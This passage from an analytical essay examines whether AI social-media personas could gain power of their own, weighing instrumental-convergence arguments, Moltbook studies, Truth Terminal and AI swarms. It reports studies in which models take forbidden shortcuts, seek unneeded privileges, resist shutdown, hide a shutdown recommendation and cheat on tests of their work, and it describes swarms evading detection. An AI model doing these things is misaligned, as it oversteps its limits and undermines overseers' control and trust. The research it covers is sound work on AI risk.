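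Platforms act more often, but their figures are hard to interpret. The rise in removals that LinkedIn reported to the EU could mean that it is catching a larger share of fake accounts or that there are more of them. Labelling also looks inconsistent, since TikTok labelled fewer than half of Janie's videos.

All these duties depend on someone being able to identify the operator. Regulators can easily reach Magazine Luiza, the retailer behind Lu do Magalu, but they would first have to find out who created Jean Philanthrope.

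## Whether a public following gives an AI system power of its own

A human celebrity can ask fans for money, labour or votes. The worry about AI personas is that a model could one day do the same for purposes nobody gave it. This worry rests on four premises:

1. An audience helps with almost any goal.
2. A lasting account stores that help between tasks.
3. Models lean, even slightly, towards gaining an audience.
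4. The model, and not only the operator, can steer what the audience does.

The worry that a public following gives an AI system power of its own depends on several assumptions. If any of them is false, the worry changes or disappears. For example, if only operators can steer an audience, a popular persona gives power to its operator rather than to the AI system. That may still be bad, but it is a familiar problem.

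### What an audience is good for

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith writes that "power is extremely useful to accomplishing objectives", almost by definition. He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, because having more options makes it more likely that one of them leads to something the agent wants. An account with 100,000 attentive readers can do nearly everything an unknown account can, and it can also ask those readers for help.

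Carlsmith's example comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents, rewarding one only for staying hidden and the other only for finding the hiders. Both teams learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps. They got no reward for doing this in itself, but it affected who could see whom. Carlsmith concedes that the game was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

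An audience can watch what the AI system it follows does, so popularity is a handicap for any plan that depends on secrecy. Attention can hurt even an openly artificial persona. LinkedIn banned Kyle Law the day after its talk, probably because of the attention. An audience is therefore useful for many goals, but mostly ones that it would support or at least not mind. It also takes time to maintain.

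Tarsney also points out that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. Suppose one persona has a million followers who enjoy its jokes, and another has $1 million and no followers. The first is better placed to spread a slogan and the second to rent computers, but neither is more powerful in general. Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. No known persona is close to that position, so the thesis is little help in predicting whether a persona would prefer followers to money, or either to being left alone.

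### Whether influence lasts as long as the account

An account can lose its influence long before it loses its name and follower list. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting leaders among the agents on Moltbook. For each day, they mapped who had commented on whom and gave every agent a PageRank score, which gives more weight to comments from agents that attract many comments themselves. The top agents' share of the total fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low, and the names at the top kept changing. When the researchers posted questions asking agents to name influential users, the answers did not converge on anyone, and agents relied on references they had made up.

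Li and colleagues measured who was drawing comments on a particular day, while Price and colleagues, who had earlier found that 1% of Moltbook accounts received 97% of the upvotes, added up votes over 12 days. An account with one very popular post therefore stayed near the top of the 12-day ranking even if people then forgot about it. This may be why the two findings seem to contradict each other.

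Their method for counting dominant agents is weak because it ranks the scores and puts the cutoff at the largest gap between adjacent scores. Some gap is nearly always the largest, so this method would find a "supernode" even in a network with no real leaders. The turnover among the top-ranked agents is better evidence that influence on Moltbook did not accumulate.

Miquela's ten years online suggest that human audiences can remember a persona for years. But the followers stay with the account, so a model loses all of them if its operator replaces it.

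### Whether models lean towards gaining followers

The best-known evidence that social rewards influence AI agents comes from *MoltNet*, which followed 148,335 agents through Moltbook's first month and collected just over a million of their posts. For each of about 45,000 agents with positive karma, the researchers found its most upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came afterwards. The share averaged about 60% among the most popular agents and fell steadily with popularity, to about 35% among mid-ranked agents. The researchers concluded that social rewards make agents post more, especially popular ones.

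The study had no comparison group for this result, and chance explains some of it. If an agent's best post were equally likely to be its first, its last or any other, the average share of its n posts that came later would be:

(n − 1) / 2n

That is 33% for an agent with three posts and 43% for one with seven. One would therefore expect a figure of 35% from agents that had posted three or four times and ignored votes.

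The formula never reaches one half, so this explanation can't account for the 60%. But an agent that posts at a steady rate and has its greatest success on day 12 of 30 will also publish 60% of its posts afterwards. Popular agents may have had their successes early, when Moltbook was new, and accounts that started early did collect far more votes than later ones.

*MoltNet* also reports that agents drifted away from their stated personas after their most popular post. Among 9,214 agents with a usable profile, the average similarity between posts and profile fell from 0.345 to 0.256, where 1 is the closest possible match, and similarity fell for 71% of the agents. Approval may have contributed little to this drift, because in a separate comparison that included comments, similarity fell from 0.509 to 0.476 over an agent's first seven days, whether or not it had just had a success.

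A surge in token creation may also have contributed. Posts that created tokens made up 57% of the data set and 96% of everything published on 9 February. They contained a line of code that looks nothing like a description of somebody's character. If these posts stayed in the comparison, they would have lowered similarity among later posts regardless of votes.

Li and colleagues tested whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's posts into blocks of ten and compared each block with the three best-scoring and three worst-scoring posts of the block before it. If agents learned from votes, each new block should resemble the best three more and the worst three less. As a control, the researchers shuffled the scores at random among the posts and repeated the calculation. The results were almost the same, so the agents apparently did not write more of what had done well.

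Both studies can be right, since an agent can drift away from its profile without drifting towards what gets votes. The second is more relevant to the question, because an agent that wanted an audience would presumably post more of what that audience liked. But its test would miss an agent that responded to votes by posting more often or at busier times. Many Moltbook posts also received so few votes that the best and worst in a block may hardly have differed.

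### Responding to reward and seeking influence

Even a firm link between votes and posting would not establish the third premise. Models might post more after receiving votes only because they respond to rewards, like a gambler who bets again after a win. The worry about power depends on models posting as a means to a further goal, as a candidate shakes hands before an election to help win office.

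An agent on Moltbook could post more after one of its posts becomes popular, even if it has no aims. A popular post attracts replies, which can start the agent's software outside its usual schedule, and each extra run is another chance to post. The model may also continue in the style of the popular post because that post is now in its context window.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found a way to separate some of these explanations, although their tasks involved office computing and had no audience. They gave ten models seven jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team. The rules allowed the shortcut in two versions of each job, but it helped with the job in only one of them.

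Going by the published rates, models took the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in one of 210 when it was useless, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Permission was the same in both versions, so usefulness probably made the difference. When the researchers blocked the official procedure and forbade the shortcut, its use rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37. Telling the model that the job was critical made no difference. Across all versions, models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs.

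These models responded only to what was useful for their current task. None of the tasks tested whether a model would build something like an audience in case it became useful later.

A larger study found less sensitivity to consequences. For *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute ran 23 models through 11 scenarios in which they could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the AI down. The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios over more than 600,000 runs. Whether the action would work had only a small effect on the models' behavior, which the researchers call "some evidence against models being strongly consequence-driven". They add that they had made this difference fairly subtle and don't know whether the models noticed it.

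Raw rates of power-seeking are also low. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated server and looked for unnecessary privileges, hidden activity and resistance to being switched off. After human checks, the models were judged to have sought power in 40 of 2,800 tasks. Rates ranged from zero to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often began the next job in the queue before anyone had assigned it. The researchers think much of this was confusion about its instructions.

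Power-seeking was also about nine times as common in tasks that took 16 to 20 steps as in those that took five or fewer. This could matter for personas that run for months, but the longer tasks were probably also harder, so it is unclear whether power-seeking would become more common over a long run of easy posts.

The argument about catastrophic risk requires more than this. Thorstad argues that it needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish one. A model that sometimes borrows another team's credits to finish a job fits a much weaker version.

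### An experiment with an audience

Researchers could adapt the comparison between a useful and a useless shortcut to social media. They would run many copies of one persona on similar new accounts and let each copy decide how much of a week to spend attracting followers, for instance by replying to popular accounts, without ever telling it to attract them. They would randomly choose which copies receive upvotes on their early posts. They would also randomly assign each copy a job due at the end of the week, either one that followers could help with, such as finding 50 volunteers, or one that they couldn't, such as sorting a set of files.

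| | Early upvotes, but followers are useless for the job | No early upvotes, but followers would help with the job |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that only responds to reward | Tries harder to attract followers | Loses interest |
| An agent that seeks influence as a means | Soon returns to the files | Keeps trying |

An agent that gathers followers to find volunteers may just be doing its job well. It would be more worrying if it also gathered followers for several unrelated jobs, or before it knew what its job was. The clearest warning sign would be if it kept gathering them after its operator had told it to stop.

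Järviniemi and colleagues explain why such comparisons are more informative than a raw rate. Researchers often adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves, and the result may then show only that a carefully built scenario can get a model to do almost anything. Changing one relevant feature and leaving the rest alone makes it easier to tell what the behaviour depends on. For a persona, the feature to change is how useful the audience is.

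### Who steered Truth Terminal's fame

The fourth premise concerns control, and people disagree about it most when they discuss Truth Terminal. According to the story that went viral in October 2024, a highly goal-driven model had used humor and persuasion to manipulate many people into acting on its behalf and giving it money. Some readers saw this as the first stage of an AI takeover.

Sceptics replied that the episode was about cryptocurrency culture and had little to do with AI. They saw the model as a mascot for a coin that came from strangers, in a culture where people give money to things that amuse them.

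The sceptics are right about the money, but they may underestimate how much it mattered that people thought an AI was involved. Lazar (2024) reports in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* that the coin's price plummeted when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that Truth Terminal was not an AI. Buyers were evidently paying partly for the idea of an AI with a fortune. A human comedian with the same jokes would probably have attracted less money.

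Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, takes a position between the two. He writes that the story is definitely not about AI acting without people, and describes Ayrey as the agent's agent. Strangers who tried to trick the model into sending them money could not succeed, because it could act only through him. But Lazar also calls the episode a "harbinger" of a very strange economy. Bots that search X for popular jokes and promote coins about them helped spread the craze, as did an exchange between Truth Terminal and another AI account, Fi. He thinks such interactions will be harder to predict than the behaviour of any single agent, and that later operators will have worse intentions than Ayrey.

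Ayrey, who approved Truth Terminal's posts, may also have had a personal financial stake in how people received them. Lazar puts Truth Terminal's holdings at about 1.93 million GOAT and treats the 1.25 million that Ayrey mentioned as Ayrey's own. Other accounts assign the 1.25 million to Truth Terminal. If Lazar is right, Ayrey's stake was worth over $800,000 on paper.

Ayrey gives the model more credit, and told Agnew that it had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". A model that can do this can steer an audience without passwords by steering the person who has them. However, Ayrey had set out to play a gullible researcher manipulated by a model, so he was unusually willing to be persuaded. He also said that Truth Terminal "reasons like a toddler", which does not suggest a long-term plan. He was unsure whether the agent in the story was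 the model, the ideas that spread from it, or the bot whose outputs he was selecting.

The viral version claims that the model's words led people to hand over money and that the model chose those words for that purpose. These claims need different evidence. The first is true, and different words would probably have brought in less money, but no evidence supports the second.

Operators who don't read posts before publication leave more decisions to the model. If the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh is telling the truth, no person decided to turn readers against Shambaugh. That would mean the model could direct public attention on one occasion, but it didn't have lasting control, because the operator could still have switched the agent off. He would have less control over an agent that paid its own bills. Because such agents are possible, Lazar asks whether the law should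 ever treat one as separate from the person who deployed it.

### Many personas at once

A slight leaning that hardly matters in one persona could matter a great deal if a million personas share it. Suppose each persona pushes public opinion on some question one unit up or one unit down. If both directions are equally likely, most of the pushes cancel out, and the typical total for n personas is only about √n units in either direction. If each persona has a 51% chance of pushing up, the average total is 0.02n units up.

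| Personas | Typical total from chance alone | Average total from a 51% leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

With 100 personas, nobody could detect the leaning. With a million, it is 20 times as large as the noise.

The pushes can also line up when nobody knows the direction in advance. One model may run many accounts, so a quirk in the model would affect them all. If ρ is the correlation between any two personas' pushes, the typical total becomes:

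√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

For 10,000 personas, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the typical total from 100 to about 1,005.

Some evidence suggests that related models share habits. Azarm and colleagues found that the two GPT-5 models were the most likely to cheat on tests of their work, each in its own way, while the Gemini models more often invented instructions. In the study by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in which a model took the shortcut. The researchers warn that they tested too few models to establish that a habit is common to a model family.

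Li and colleagues found that each agent's posts on Moltbook changed in their own direction over time, if they changed at all. This rules out a strong shared trend, but such a test would barely detect a leaning as slight as 51%.

Ten thousand AI personas that each want a larger audience are mostly rivals for the same viewers, so their shared goal would not automatically give them shared power. Their influence adds up only if they use it for the same purpose, such as recommending one product or supporting one candidate. A political slant in the underlying model could lead them to do this even if none of them wanted followers.

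Overlapping audiences reduce the total further. If ten personas have 10,000 followers each, but 8,000 of those people follow all ten, the group reaches 28,000 people, not 100,000. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites an extreme case from Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content. Taken as a share of all views, 70% means the average person in that 1% saw about 230 times as much as the average person outside it. Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

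Some overlap can still be useful to an operator, because hearing the same opinion from ten apparently independent people is more convincing than hearing it ten times from one. Schroeder and colleagues fear that AI will make such false consensus easy to produce. They describe swarms of personas that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a common aim in different styles, adapt to reactions and need little supervision. One person could run thousands of personas. Older detection systems look for accounts that behave alike, so varied slang and posting times would help a swarm evade them.

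This scenario doesn't depend on models having any leaning of their own, because a person gives the agents their common direction. That person holds the power, at least while the swarm follows orders. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that large groups of agents could develop norms their operators did not intend, but present this as a projection. They propose constant monitoring for coordinated behaviour, with public audits, and optional tools that warn users about posts likely to come from a swarm. They expect these measures to make running a swarm more expensive and risky, but not to stop every swarm.

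Swarms could also make established personas more valuable. If artificial accounts fill feeds, Schroeder and colleagues expect people and ranking algorithms to rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. A persona that had already built a following would then have an advantage that newcomers could not easily match, whether or not it deserved more trust.

### Losing influence without a takeover

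In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even if no AI system sought power. Economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and participation. As AI replaces more of both, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and voting or consumer choice may become less effective at correcting them. Losses in one area can then speed up losses in another, since money affects politics and culture affects both.

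A company that can run a popular AI persona for a few dollars a day has less need of a human performer, who might refuse a script or criticise a sponsor. If thousands of companies chose personas over performers for ordinary commercial reasons, fewer people would have a say in what everyone else watches, even though no single persona would be especially powerful.

The argument is weaker for audiences than for jobs, because a persona that sells things still needs human viewers, and they can leave. The AI Village lost most of its donations once the novelty wore off. Viewers' ability to leave would offer less protection if software made up much of the audience, as it does on Moltbook, and advertisers or ranking systems treated the software's votes as evidence of what people like. Platforms could watch for this by publishing the share of viewing time that goes to artificial personas and the share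 of those personas' views that comes from people.
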